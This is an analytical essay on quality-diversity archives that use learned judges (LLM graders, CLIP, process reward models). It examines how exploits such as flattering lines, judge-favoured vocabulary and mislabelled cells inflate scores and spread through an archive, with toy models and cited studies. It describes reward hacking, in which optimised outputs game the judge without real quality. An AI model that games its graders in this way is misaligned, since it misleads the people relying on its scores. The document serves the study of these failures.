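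A small exploit may be invisible in any one text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing number of goblins in the metaphors of the company's models to a reward for a playful, "nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task. A user can find a single goblin charming and would notice the problem only after finding one in every cell.

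### Choosing between rivals for one cell

The 2023 judge's scores lost correlation at the top of the scale, and newer work on choosing the best of several answers found a close parallel. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have.

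An archive also chooses between similar texts, because candidates for the same cell share a descriptor and often an ancestor. A judge may correctly rate the archive's sonnets as generally better than its limericks without reliably picking the better of two limericks. The rank correlation of 0.84 that Guo and colleagues found for their creative-writing judge is therefore less reassuring than it looks, unless it also holds within cells.

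Coarse scoring adds to the difficulty because it produces ties. In Landesberg's benchmark, the judge scored 67% of the pairs as ties. Ties could also arise in the poetry archive of Bradley and colleagues, who departed from the usual rule by giving a new poem with a tied score a 50% chance of replacing the elite. A poem with an undeserved 10 could lose its cell, but only by chance and only to another poem marked 10.

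Judges do little better when the texts are creative. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) asked 14 language models which of two pieces of writing people preferred. The models were right 53.9% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The best reached 68.7% in English, and models with stronger reasoning had no clear advantage. A reward model trained for such judgements reached 81.8%. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found a rank correlation of typically 0.35 or less between language models and human panels.

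*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. A language model's novelty scores predicted which passages expert writers preferred, and each extra point of difference in novelty multiplied the odds of preference by 1.88. The same judge's scores for "pragmaticality", roughly whether the wording suits its context, did not predict the experts' choices. A judge may be useful for one narrow question and poor at another, so the wording of the question matters as much here as it did in the vegetable archive.

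Some biases would also do less harm in an archive than elsewhere. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a language-model judge strongly preferred stories by language models to stories by people, even with authorship hidden. If an archive held only machine-written texts and the judge added two points to each, every cell would keep the same winner. The bias matters when some texts benefit more than others. Human-written seeds could then lose their cells to machine rewrites that are no better, and the rewrites most typical of a language model could beat the others.

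The newer evidence closest to what an archive does comes from repeated revision under one judge. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes experiments in which one model repeatedly graded another's revisions. The grades could keep rising while the true quality fell. Wahi reports a case from a production system that searched for better prompts. One change raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge was more likely to pass, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

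In both cases the exploit was in text that the model read again, so the model's weights didn't need to change. Elites that serve as examples are also read again. A newer writing model probably needs no seeds to avoid URLs and copied headings, so that part of the 2023 result may no longer apply. But a fluent model can still drift towards long, solemn or self-admiring prose, and nobody appears to have tested whether three plain human-written examples would prevent this.

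## How does an exploit found in one cell reach the others?

The repeated sentences in the vegetable archive could have got there in two ways. The search may have discovered separately, in one cell after another, that repetition scores well. Or it may have discovered this once, after which the repetitive text served as an example for texts in other cells. Inheritance can fill an archive much faster than separate discovery, but only if the exploit meets three conditions:

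1. An item with the exploit outscores the honest elites, meaning those that hold their cells without it.
2. The exploit survives when the algorithm alters the item.
3. The exploit still raises the score in the cell where the altered item lands.

The small poetry archive shows how an exploit can fall short of the first condition. Suppose the overrated limerick, which deserves a 4 but scores 7 because of its flattering last line, has offspring that keep the line and are no better, so they also score 7. A happy haiku beats the occupant's 6, and a happy sonnet and a dark limerick enter empty cells. But a dark haiku only ties the occupant's 7, and a dark sonnet loses to the occupant's 8. The line ends up in four of the six cells, and only better poems containing it could take the other two.

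An offspring also has to change enough to win a new cell without losing the exploit. In the classifier archive of Nguyen and colleagues, every new picture competes in all 1,000 cells, so an exact copy of an elite could not win any cell, because its parent has already competed in all of them. In the poetry archive, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a different genre and tone, which pushes the new poem out of its parent's cell, but they did not ask it to drop a flattering last line.

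### How the image and text exploits compare

AlexNet often assigned higher confidence to evolved patterns than to real photographs. The patterns evolved for related classes looked alike, which suggests that patterns still work after being altered and also work in neighbouring cells. Softmax makes it harder for them to spread beyond those cells.

The CLIPMasterPrints of Freiberger and colleagues clearly score well across captions and outscore most of the real paintings. It is less certain that they would keep their high scores after breeding, because blurring one square of such an image greatly lowered its score.

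Repetitive opinions scored 0.99 across the vegetable archive, and the headings copied into new texts show that the writer carries phrases over from one text to the next. Under an embedding judge, texts that resemble the query probably meet all three conditions, since a near-copy of the query is easy to copy again and can score well in any cell.

### A toy model of spread

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how much inheritance matters. The archive has 100 cells, and the search evaluates 10,000 candidates. Each new candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring an exploit by accident, and a candidate with the exploit outscores any elite without it in any cell.

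Suppose first that the cells are isolated, so that nothing bred in one cell can enter another. If the evaluations divide evenly, each cell receives 100 candidates, and the chance that at least one of them has the exploit is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.095$$

The exploit therefore takes about 9.5% of the cells.

Now let offspring move between cells. Write $x$ for the share of cells that the exploit holds. At each evaluation, the algorithm draws a random parent, which has the exploit with chance $x$. The offspring keeps the exploit with chance $r$ and lands in a random cell, where it meets an honest elite with chance $1 - x$. If all of this happens, the exploit gains one cell out of 100, so its share grows on average by

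$$\Delta x = \frac{r\,x(1-x)}{100}$$

per evaluation. This is logistic growth, the pattern of an infection in a fixed population. Going from a share $x_0$ to a share $x_1$ takes about

$$t = \frac{100}{r}\,\ln\frac{x_1(1-x_0)}{x_0(1-x_1)}$$

evaluations. With $r = 0.5$, the exploit spreads from one cell as follows:

| Share of cells with the exploit | Evaluations since it held 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 480 |
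| 50% | 920 |
| 90% | 1,360 |
| 99% | 1,840 |

The exploit spreads slowly at first, taking about 200 evaluations to reach a second cell, but once it occupies half of the archive, it takes over another cell every eight evaluations. The first exploit arises by accident after 1,000 evaluations on average, so it would typically occupy nearly every cell with about 7,000 evaluations left.

The result depends heavily on $r$. If the exploit survives only one alteration in ten, spreading from 1% to 99% takes about 9,200 evaluations, which is most of the budget.

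### What slows an exploit down

Offspring usually resemble their parents, so they often land in the same cell or a nearby one. Suppose the 100 cells form a single row and every offspring lands next to its parent. Then only the elites at the two ends of an exploited stretch can spread the exploit to new cells. With $r = 0.5$, the exploit spreads at a constant rate of one cell every 200 evaluations, so after 10,000 evaluations it has reached only about 50 more cells. In a grid with two or more descriptors, exploited cells have more neighbours, so the exploit would spread faster than in a row but more slowly than if offspring landed at random.

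A cell-specific exploit can also spread only to the cells where it raises the score. If it works only for ten kinds of lizard, it can take over those ten cells quickly, but it won't spread further however long the search runs.

Elites that don't use the exploit can also keep their cells if they already score near the maximum. If 20 of the 100 cells hold such poems with a score of 10 out of 10, and a tie doesn't displace an elite, the exploit can spread only to the other 80 cells. This protection is much weaker on a continuous scale, where a text that uses the exploit can nearly always score slightly higher.

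### What speeds it up

An exploit has more chances to spread in some archives than in the toy model. When a new picture competes in every cell, it may win several cells in one evaluation, as a CLIPMasterPrint would.

The rule for choosing parents can also help an exploit spread. To spend less effort on cells that had stopped producing improvements, Lehman and colleagues gave each cell a counter that started at 10 and determined its relative chance of supplying a parent. If an offspring replaced no elite, the parent cell's counter fell by one. If the offspring displaced elites in other cells, the counters of the parent cell and the cells it had won returned to 10.

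This rule is sensible when scores are accurate, but it favours an exploit as long as the exploit keeps winning cells. Suppose 99 honest cells have stalled and their counters have dropped to 1, while the one cell with an exploit still has a counter of 10. That cell makes up 1% of the archive but supplies 10/109, or about 9%, of the parents. The advantage fades when the exploit has no more cells to win.

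Language-model archives often generate new entries from several elites at once. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* gave its language model three examples in each prompt. If the three are independent random draws and 1% of elites contain an exploit, about 3% of prompts contain it. The exploit would then spread faster at first than it would with one example per prompt, provided that one bad example is enough for the model to copy it.

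The writer may instead copy a feature only when it appears in at least two of the three examples. When 1% of elites have the exploit, about 0.03% of prompts would meet this condition, so the exploit would barely spread. But when half of the elites have it, half of the prompts would qualify. Such an exploit could stay rare for a long time and then suddenly take over the archive. The slower version of the search, which replaced one stored example at a time, would make the early stage less predictable, because an exploit could by chance stay in a line of prompts for several rounds.

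Mixing elites could also spread an exploit among pictures or robots. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) reports that elites from different cells are often close together in the search space because good solutions have features in common, and it introduces a way of altering elites that uses these correlations. An offspring on the line between two parents keeps any value the parents share, so it would keep a shared exploit as well as a shared useful feature.

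### How often elites come from another cell

Goal switching, in which one cell's offspring takes over another cell, roughly shows how closely real archives match the toy model. The best figures come from Innovation Engines, archives that use a classifier's classes as cells and its confidence as the score.

In *Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (2024), small evolved networks produced waveforms, which passed through a chain of filters and effects, and a classifier called YAMNet scored each sound in about 500 classes. On average, a class's elite changed 34.3 times during a run, and in 21.7 of those changes (63.2%) the new elite's parent came from another class. The paper reports 17.9% for the earlier Innovation Engine that made pictures.

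If a parent's class had no influence on which cell its offspring won, nearly all replacements in an archive of 500 classes would be goal switches. Both figures are well below that, so the parent's class does have an influence. The two archives differ in medium, judge and method of generating items, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the gap.

These figures can be used to correct the toy model. If 63.2% of offspring land in a random other cell and the rest stay in the parent's cell, then with $r = 0.5$ the spread from 1% to 99% takes about 2,900 evaluations instead of 1,840. If only 17.9% land in another cell, it takes about 10,300, slightly more than the whole budget. The correction is rough because the published figures count only offspring that won a cell, and the share of all offspring that landed elsewhere could be quite different.

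Goal switching was even more common in a more recent archive of sounds, where new elites almost always descended from the elite of a different cell (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*). The cells were squares on a two-dimensional map of acoustic features, and a slight change in a sound may move it to the next square. A high rate of goal switching therefore doesn't mean that features travel far in each generation. Many short moves could still carry an exploit across the map, but more slowly than if offspring landed in random cells.

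*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) measured how similar the cells that offspring take over are to their parents' cells. Each cell combines several objectives, and an offspring needs votes from enough of them to replace the elite. With five objectives per cell, two cells shared 1.87 objectives on average, while a cell taken over by an offspring shared an average of 1.90 to 1.92 with the parent's cell. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so offspring in this system moved to dissimilar cells almost as readily as to similar ones.

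When the same study kept offspring in the parent's cell, the archive had fewer replacements and ended with more unique solutions. Letting each offspring take only one cell also left more unique solutions than letting it take any number. A shared exploit would appear in these counts as one solution filling many cells, but so would a good compromise between objectives.

### Good ideas use the same route

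Researchers value goal switching because it helps a search escape dead ends. When no small change can improve a cell's elite, a different type of solution from another cell may replace it. *AI-GAs* (2019) describes how innovations in one cell "rapidly spread to many other niches", where they become the basis for more specialised innovations. It compares this to the four-legged body plan, which spread into many habitats and led to a great variety of animals.

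Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) offer evidence that such intermediate solutions, often called stepping stones, are useful. They tried to recreate pictures that people had evolved by hand, a task at which earlier searches had failed when they aimed directly at the target. Quality-diversity search matched the pictures far better than objective-based search did. Because the target is a known picture, an improvement in the match is much less open to dispute than a higher score from a learned judge.

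But goal switching isn't always necessary for a high score. In the 2024 sound study, separate single-goal searches for ten of the classes scored about as well as the archive had on those classes, though their networks were much more complex and the results varied widely. The researchers suspect that their narrow choice of classes may have favoured the single-goal searches.

The replacement rule uses only the score, so an exploit from another cell can spread in the same way as a good idea. A useful rhyme scheme and a flattering last line can both help a haiku's offspring take over a limerick's cell, and both count as goal switches. A goal-switch rate of 63.2% therefore measures how much movement occurred between cells, but not how much of it improved true quality. Blocking this movement would confine an exploit to the cells that discover it independently, but the search would also lose the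 stepping stones that other cells provide.

None of these studies follows a known exploit from parent to offspring across cells. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) traces the ancestry of an archive's elites, but these are useful robot designs rather than exploits. Nguyen and colleagues come closer when they attribute the resemblance among their lizard pictures to shared descent, although one cannot tell from a finished picture which cell its pattern came from. The argument that exploits spread between cells in archives with learned judges therefore relies on these resemblances, the rates of goal switching and the replacement rule.

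A fairly simple direct test would be to plant a fixed flattering line in one poem, record the parents of every later elite, and count the cells that the line reaches by descent. The same records would show how often the line survives a rewrite, which is $r$ in the toy model and is only a guess there.

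## What goes wrong when a learned model also assigns the cells?

A poem faces little competition in a cell that is empty or holds a weak poem. When a learned model assigns the cells, a poem of the wrong kind can get into such a cell if the model classifies it as the right kind.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* includes a three-line romantic poem that GPT-4 classified as a sonnet and rated 7 out of 10. A sonnet has fourteen lines, and this poem is much closer to the haiku that the search started from. In an archive with no romantic sonnet, the poem would fill that cell, and a real romantic sonnet rated 6 could not displace it.

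In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4 didn't always recognise the genre it had been told to write. When asked for limericks, it sometimes wrote poems with several five-line verses and then classified them as hymns. The researchers suspect that religious imagery and the number of verses led to this classification.

### Full coverage with two kinds of poem

Suppose that a search has filled all six cells of the small poetry archive and that every score is correct. A reader then names the kind of each poem:

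| Cell | Score | Kind according to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Happy haiku | 6 | Happy haiku |
| Dark haiku | 7 | Dark haiku |
| Happy sonnet | 7 | Happy haiku |
| Dark sonnet | 6 | Dark haiku |
| Happy limerick | 5 | Happy haiku |
| Dark limerick | 5 | Dark haiku |

The archive's reported coverage is 6/6 and its reported QD-score is 36. If the reader refiles the poems and keeps the best of each kind, coverage falls to 2/6 and the QD-score to 14. The other four cells were false coverage because their poems were not of the kind on the label.

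A programming experiment in the same study shows that coverage can reveal little about variety. GPT-4 wrote programs to sort a list and classified them into nine cells by readability and efficiency. One method rewrote elites from the archive, and the other asked for a new program each time. Both filled six cells, but 95 of the 100 programs from the second method used bubble sort, compared with 47 of the 100 from the archive method. The descriptors did not ask for different algorithms, so the labels may have been right, but a programmer looking for different ways to sort a list would have learned nothing from the coverage figure.

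At least one label in that archive is doubtful. An insertion sort, which is slow on long lists, was the elite in the cell for easy-to-read programs with efficient running time. A quick sort, which is usually much faster, was the elite in a cell for programs that balance running time and memory.

### How often people agreed with the labels

The researchers compared the model's labels for the opinions and stories with those of their human annotators. They grouped the 20 cells into three categories, such as negative, neutral and positive, and counted only the two middle cells as neutral.

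| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 73% |
| Model with one annotator | 73% |
| Model with both, where the annotators agreed | 82% |
| Model with both, where they agreed on a label other than neutral | 95% |

By this measure, the model's labels matched a person's as often as another person's did. The figures imply that when the annotators disagreed, the model's label nearly always matched one of theirs, so many of the disputed texts were probably borderline. The 95% is less impressive than it looks because it excludes both the disputed texts and the neutral ones. Most of the model's clear errors were on texts that both annotators called neutral, and putting such a text in a horror or romance cell creates false coverage.

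Three categories are also a coarse test of 20 cells. A text placed in cell 1 that belongs in cell 7 counts as correct, because both cells are in the first category.

Accuracy also depended on which texts the search produced. In the story archive that ran from horror to romance, the model and the annotators agreed 80% of the time when the search started from human-written seeds and 40% of the time when it didn't, with only five stories in each set. In the unseeded set, annotators often chose neutral even for stories from the extreme cells. The published ratings and human QD-score for that set are possible only if each annotator used two of the three categories, although the researchers had picked the stories from cells spread across the scale.

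An archive can improve in quality while its labels become less reliable. The model agreed with people on genre 80% of the time without worked examples of horror and romance, but only 50% to 67% of the time with them. Most of the disagreements were about stories that the model labelled romance. Yet people gave the stories from the runs with eight examples higher quality ratings, 4.03 compared with 3.43.

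### Where one cell ends and the next begins

Each opinion's descriptor runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative". These probabilities bunch at the extremes, so with 20 cells of equal width, most opinions landed at the ends of the scale and a middle cell stayed empty. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* therefore used cells that are narrow at the ends and wide in the middle. The first seven cells together cover 0 to 0.05, and a single middle cell covers 0.20 to 0.50.

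Suppose seven opinions have descriptor values of 0.003, 0.007, 0.012, 0.017, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.045. With equal cells, they all fall in the same cell, so only one is kept and coverage is 5%. With unequal cells, the same seven opinions can each have their own cell, which raises coverage to 35%.

Whether the extra cells hold real variety depends on what the small differences mean. The descriptor measures how certain the model is that an opinion is positive, which is only loosely related to how strongly the writer feels, so a mild but unmistakable complaint can get the same value as a furious one. Even so, the researchers found that the unequal cells gave a significantly higher QD-score and a wider range of opinions, from calling vegetables disgusting to preferring them to meat.

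For stories ranging from horror to romance, the same boundaries had the opposite effect, making the QD-score significantly lower than with equal cells. Most stories landed in the middle, and the horror side lacked high-scoring elites. But the stories at the ends were more extreme, with poisoning and organ extraction where the equal cells had barbed wire and a shooting. A user who wanted striking stories might reasonably prefer the archive with the lower QD-score.

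### When the label is right and the story is wrong

In another test, the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected the other character, so the two hardly interacted. A story about only a spy leaves little doubt about who the hero is, so its label can be correct. The descriptor therefore favored stories that dropped one of the two characters who made the story interesting.

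The quality score should have prevented this, since it was meant to reward stories about both characters. But a story needs little quality to enter a nearly empty cell, and one that drops the politician may reach the far end of the scale more easily than one that develops both. Choosing a different axis can remove this shortcut, although the researchers point out that the search will still ignore any kind of variety that nobody specifies, such as first-person versus third-person narration.

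### Cells made from CLIP vectors and example images

Some newer archives have no named categories. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) evolve two opposing sides, such as armies in a battle game, improving one side at a time against fixed opponents from the other. They record each contest on video, use CLIP to turn the frames into vectors, and join the vectors into one list of 2,560 numbers. Contests with similar lists belong to the same cell.

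A grid with 2,560 dimensions would have far too many cells, so the archive keeps a limited number of centres and moves them as it finds new behaviour. Suppose the archive has one dimension and room for three centres, at 0, 1 and 5. A new item at 7 is 2 away from its nearest centre, while the closest two centres are only 1 apart, so the item becomes a centre and the archive drops the one at 1. An item at 5.5 is only 0.5 from the centre at 5, so it must beat the elite there.

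The item at 7 gets a place regardless of its score. An army that loses badly can therefore replace a good one if its video is unusual enough by CLIP's measure. All the cells fill once the archive has found as many items as it can hold, so the number of filled cells doesn't measure variety. The centres do spread out over time, but only in distance as measured by CLIP.

The hiker archive of Tjanaka and colleagues also has centres, but the user supplies them as example images. A new image goes to the cell whose example is nearest, so even an image that resembles none of the examples gets a cell.

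Tjanaka and colleagues also tested this with pictures made of triangles, using 1,000 handwritten digits as the examples and pixel difference as the distance. All four algorithms filled more than 98% of the cells. They think this was easy because the digits look alike, so pictures that differ only slightly can fill the archive. With pictures of clothing as the examples, the best algorithm filled 72%. In both tests, the score was an exact calculation of how closely a picture matched its example, so a poor likeness could fill an empty cell but would score badly.

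### One model for the score and the cell

In the hiker archive, CLIP both assigns the landscape and scores the match. If the generator leaves white specks on a face and CLIP misclassifies them as snow, the error puts the face in a snowy cell and also raises its score there.

If one model assigned the cells and another judged quality, both would have to make a mistake about the same face for it to be put in the wrong cell and overrated there. Suppose one model wrongly assigns one face in ten to a snowy landscape, and the other overrates one face in ten for its match with snow. If their errors are independent, about one face in a hundred is affected by both. With a single model, one mistake can cause both errors, so they could affect as many as one face in ten. Two models trained on similar pictures would probably fall in between.

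CLIP has a third role in the hiker archive, because the neural network that guides Discount Model Search takes each face's CLIP vector as input. If CLIP gives two very different faces nearly the same vector, the network can hardly distinguish them.

The battle archive of Anne and colleagues avoids the double error because the score comes from the battle's outcome. CLIP can mistake an ordinary manoeuvre for a new one and give it a cell, but the mistake does not help the army win.

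### Learning the descriptors from people

In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learn the descriptors from human judgements of similarity. A person might see three pictures and decide whether the first is more like the second or the third. They don't have to say how the pictures differ, which helps when the difference is hard to put into words.

Training turns these choices into distances. If a person judges picture $a$ to be more like $b$ than like $c$, a standard loss for the three pictures is

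$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; D(a,b) - D(a,c) + m\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two pictures' descriptors and $m$ is a margin. With distances of 1.2 and 1.0 and a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces it by moving $a$ towards $b$ and away from $c$. The archive then divides the learned space into cells.

Training the descriptors on people's similarity judgements ties the cells more closely to variety that people notice, but a learned model still assigns the cells. It may misplace strange pictures if nobody judged anything like them, and rewarding the search for filling empty cells pushes it towards such pictures. Similarity judgements also leave the quality score unchanged, and two unrecognisable pictures can look different enough to a person that they rightly belong in different cells.

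### Labels that change and labels that recur

Random error can also put a solution in the wrong cell, as when a simulated robot walks mostly on its left leg in one trial and its right leg in the next.

Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) address this in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* with the Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm, or ARIA. It starts from an existing archive and alters the elites to make them more likely to land in their own cells, as well as to raise their scores. For an item $x$ in cell $c$, the probability of landing there is

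$$p_c(x) = \Pr\bigl(d(x) \in c\bigr)$$

where the descriptor $d(x)$ can change from one evaluation to the next. In tests on an optimisation problem and two simulated robot tasks, the researchers report that ARIA improved the quality and coverage of archives by at least 50%. This is useful for robots because a controller that reliably walks on its left leg really does belong in the left-leg cell.

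With a learned descriptor, an item can land in the same cell every time and still not belong there. If GPT-4 always calls the three-line poem a sonnet, $p_c(x)$ is 1 and ARIA has nothing to improve. For a poem that GPT-4 only sometimes calls a sonnet, raising $p_c(x)$ might mean writing a better sonnet or adding whatever misled GPT-4.

A majority vote over repeated labels has the same limitation. Suppose GPT-4 calls a poem a sonnet 60% of the time and a haiku otherwise. With nine independent labels, the majority is "sonnet" 73% of the time. Voting reduces the chance of a wrong cell from 40% to 27% if the poem is a sonnet, but raises it from 60% to 73% if the poem is a haiku.

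## Does an archive resist exploitation better than a search for one winner?

Ordinary searches also exploit their judges, so the errors found in archives do not by themselves count against archives. It is more useful to compare an archive with a simpler search that uses the same judge and budget. In an unpublished comparison, Nguyen and colleagues saw no difference between using an archive and evolving pictures for one class at a time. Both methods keep the picture with AlexNet's highest confidence for each class, so there was little reason to expect one to produce more recognisable pictures than the other.

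### Human ratings of five ways to write

The human study in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* compared the archive with four other methods. All five had the same writer, judge, budget and human-written seeds, but differed in the examples that they gave the writer after the start:

- The fixed prompt always contained the three human-written texts.
- The shuffled prompt contained the same three texts in a changing order.
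- Random search drew examples from everything written so far.
- Quality-only search drew them from the 100 texts with the highest scores.
- The archive drew them from its elites.

The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Method | Opinions | Stories by genre | Stories by ending | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.13 |
| Shuffled prompt | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.50 |
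| Random search | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.30 |
| Quality-only search | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.53 |
| Archive | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.90 |

Overall, the archive beat quality-only search by 0.37 points. It was clearly ahead for both kinds of story, but for opinions it had the lowest rating of all five methods. The judge's category labels also matched people's labels for 83% of the archive's texts, compared with 63% for quality-only search. Agreement on categories doesn't show that the archive's quality scores were more accurate.

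The two prompts without any breeding contained the same human-written texts and differed only in their order, yet their ratings differed by 0.9 to 1.4 points for each kind of text, and not always in the same direction. This gives a rough idea of how noisy the ratings are. The researchers point out that language models can be sensitive to the order of examples, but each rating comes from only five texts, so chance may explain much of the difference. The gaps between the archive and quality-only search were smaller, between 0.6 and 0.9 points, so they are weak evidence for either method.

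Even with the fixed prompt, the judge selected texts, because the researchers sorted the output into cells and took the best-scored text from each. The fixed prompt's high rating therefore doesn't show that a user should avoid search altogether. However, there was no inheritance, since a text with an exploit could not become an example for later ones. The high rating fits the idea that breeding from overrated texts does more harm than selecting them once.

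Copying may also explain some of the fixed prompt's high ratings. The raters gave all five of its opinions the top mark, but the researchers noticed that its texts repeated ideas and expressions from the human-written examples and sometimes copied whole segments. A user who wants new texts would value such copies less than the raters did. On the human QD-score, which takes both quality and variety into account, the archive and the fixed prompt scored almost the same, at 0.772 and 0.767, and quality-only search scored 0.650.

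None of these ratings compares the single best text from each method. The five texts for quality-only search came from cells spread along the scale, although that search was not designed to fill them. Its late texts tended to share phrases and a writing style, which is a serious fault in a collection but would not matter to someone who wanted one good story.

### Do more cells dilute selection?

An archive might limit exploitation simply by dividing the candidates among cells. If 2,000 texts compete for 20 cells, each cell receives 100 candidates on average, but with 100 cells each receives 20. In the earlier model of error selection, with judge errors as variable as true quality, the change to 100 cells lowers an elite's expected error from 1.77 to 1.32, but it also lowers the elite's expected true quality by the same amount.

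*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* provides a partial test by comparing story archives that used one descriptor, either genre or ending, with archives that used both. Adding the second descriptor raised the number of cells from 20 to 100, while the budget stayed at 2,000 texts. The top score was usually lower with 100 cells. Archives that started with one descriptor and added the other halfway through usually ended with a higher top score than archives that used both from the start.

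This result probably comes from the way the search breeds new texts. A search with 100 cells uses many of its texts to fill empty cells, and the weak texts in those cells then serve as examples for later ones, which leaves less time to refine the texts that already score well. Smaller contests cannot explain the result. The best-scored text always holds its own cell, so if the texts were independent draws, the number of cells would not affect the highest score.

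However, dividing the search does not always make it a weaker optimiser. For opinions and for stories sorted by ending, the archive reached a higher top score more often than quality-only search did, but quality-only search did better in the 100-cell comparison. The researchers credit the archive's success to goal switching.

An archive that raises the top score from 0.8 to 0.9 has probably found a better text. But scores above 0.995 no longer followed human ratings, so a search that is better at reaching them is also better at finding texts that the judge overrates. Variety can therefore increase exploitation by making the search more effective.

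The QD-score cannot show whether an archive resists exploitation better, because it also increases with coverage. In the 100-cell comparison, even a search that ignored quality and rewarded unfamiliar combinations of genre and ending had a significantly higher QD-score than quality-only search.

The comparison of 20 and 100 cells included no human ratings of the stories, so the lower top scores could mean less exploitation, worse stories or both. A direct test would keep the judge and the budget fixed, fill archives of 1, 20 and 100 cells, with the single cell representing a search for one winner, and have people rate every elite without seeing its score. If elites with the same judge score got higher average human ratings in the larger archives, that would show that extra cells reduce overrating. The human ratings of each archive's top-scored text would show what a user who wants only one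 text gains or loses from the extra cells.

### Counting exploits with an exact check

In mathematics, a program can check true quality by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used this to study process reward models, which are learned judges that grade each step of a solution. They started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the judge's score. For a correct solution $x$ and an edited version $x'$ with a wrong answer, the gain from the exploit is

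$$\ell(x, x') = \max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for the whole solution, between 0 and 1. Edits that leave the answer correct have a gain of zero. The archive had 25 cells, for five kinds of edit in five sizes, and kept the edit with the largest gain in each.

With 45 evaluations per solution, MAP-Elites found exploits in 10 of the 25 cells, while a search for the single strongest exploit found them in only 3. Random edits and a systematic pass through the grid each found them in 12, so MAP-Elites found exploits in more cells than the search for the strongest one because it tried many kinds of edit, not because it bred from its elites. The grid is so small that 45 evaluations are enough to try every cell.

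These figures show that one judge can have weaknesses in many cells, and that a search for a single winner may reveal only a few of them. This gives the pessimistic view some support, but it also makes archives useful for deliberately finding a judge's mistakes. The figures don't predict how many elites in a poetry archive would be overrated, because these searches were looking for exploits, whereas a search for good poems finds them by accident.

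Any rise in the score counted as an exploit, so many of the exploits were slight. The search found an exploit for 16.8% of the 107 problems analyzed, but it raised the score by more than 0.1 for only 3.7%. The largest gain was 0.294. The experiment has an independent measure of quality, but it does not show how the number of cells affects exploitation, because the grid always had 25 cells.

### A deceptive score is not a wrong score

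Archives have a good record on problems with a deceptive score, which is highest at a true solution but drops along the way there. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck on these problems. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) explains that genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning typically converge on poor solutions to them. A mistaken judge is a different problem, so this record doesn't show that archives help there too.

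Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, tested several methods on 100 generated mazes. A small neural network steered an agent through a square maze, six cells to a side, from one corner to the exit in the opposite corner. An agent that reached the exit scored 1. Otherwise, its score depended on how near it was to the exit at the end, in a straight line:

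$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the exit}}{\text{distance from the start to the exit}}$$

Suppose a dead end stops one unit short of the exit, on the wrong side of a wall. The exit is about 7.07 units from the start, so an agent in the dead end scores 0.86. To get around the wall, it may have to pass a point 3.5 units from the exit, where it would score only 0.50. A greedy search rejects agents that stop there. An archive with cells for different stopping points keeps one of them, and that agent's offspring may reach the exit.

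| Method | Found the exit at some point | Returned a solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (soft actor-critic) | 18.3% | 16.3% |
| Evolution strategy, score only | 60.0% | 17.7% |
| Evolution strategy, score and novelty | 63.5% | 21.9% |
| MAP-Elites, cells by stopping point | 86.8% | 86.8% |

MAP-Elites solved far more mazes than the other methods, partly because its archive stores what it finds, while the evolution strategies often found the exit and then lost it. Even if every exit found had counted, MAP-Elites would still have led by more than 20 percentage points.

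In this experiment, no agent could score higher than one that reached the exit, so once the archive had found such an agent, the replacement rule kept it. Suppose that a faulty sensor gives a score of 1.2 to any agent that stops in a certain dead end. The score is now wrong as well as deceptive. A greedy search may never find that dead end, but an archive explores more of the maze and probably will. A user who takes the highest-scoring agent from the archive then gets one that is stuck.

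The archive may still hold a real solution, depending on its descriptors. If it assigns agents to cells by where they stop, agents at the exit and agents in the faulty dead end are in different cells, so the false score cannot displace the real solution. Feiden and Garcke also tested cells based on the main direction of movement in each fifth of the journey. With these cells, an agent that reaches the exit could compete with one that takes a similar route to the dead end, and the agent in the dead end would win.

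Sorting agents by where they stopped also meant that the score had little influence on which ones the archive kept. MAP-Elites divided the maze into 2,304 small squares, and the distance score can vary by only about 0.025 within one square. The archive succeeded largely because it kept agents from all over the maze whatever their scores. Sorting poems by genre and tone doesn't provide similar protection, because a flattering last line can raise a poem's score without moving it to another cell.

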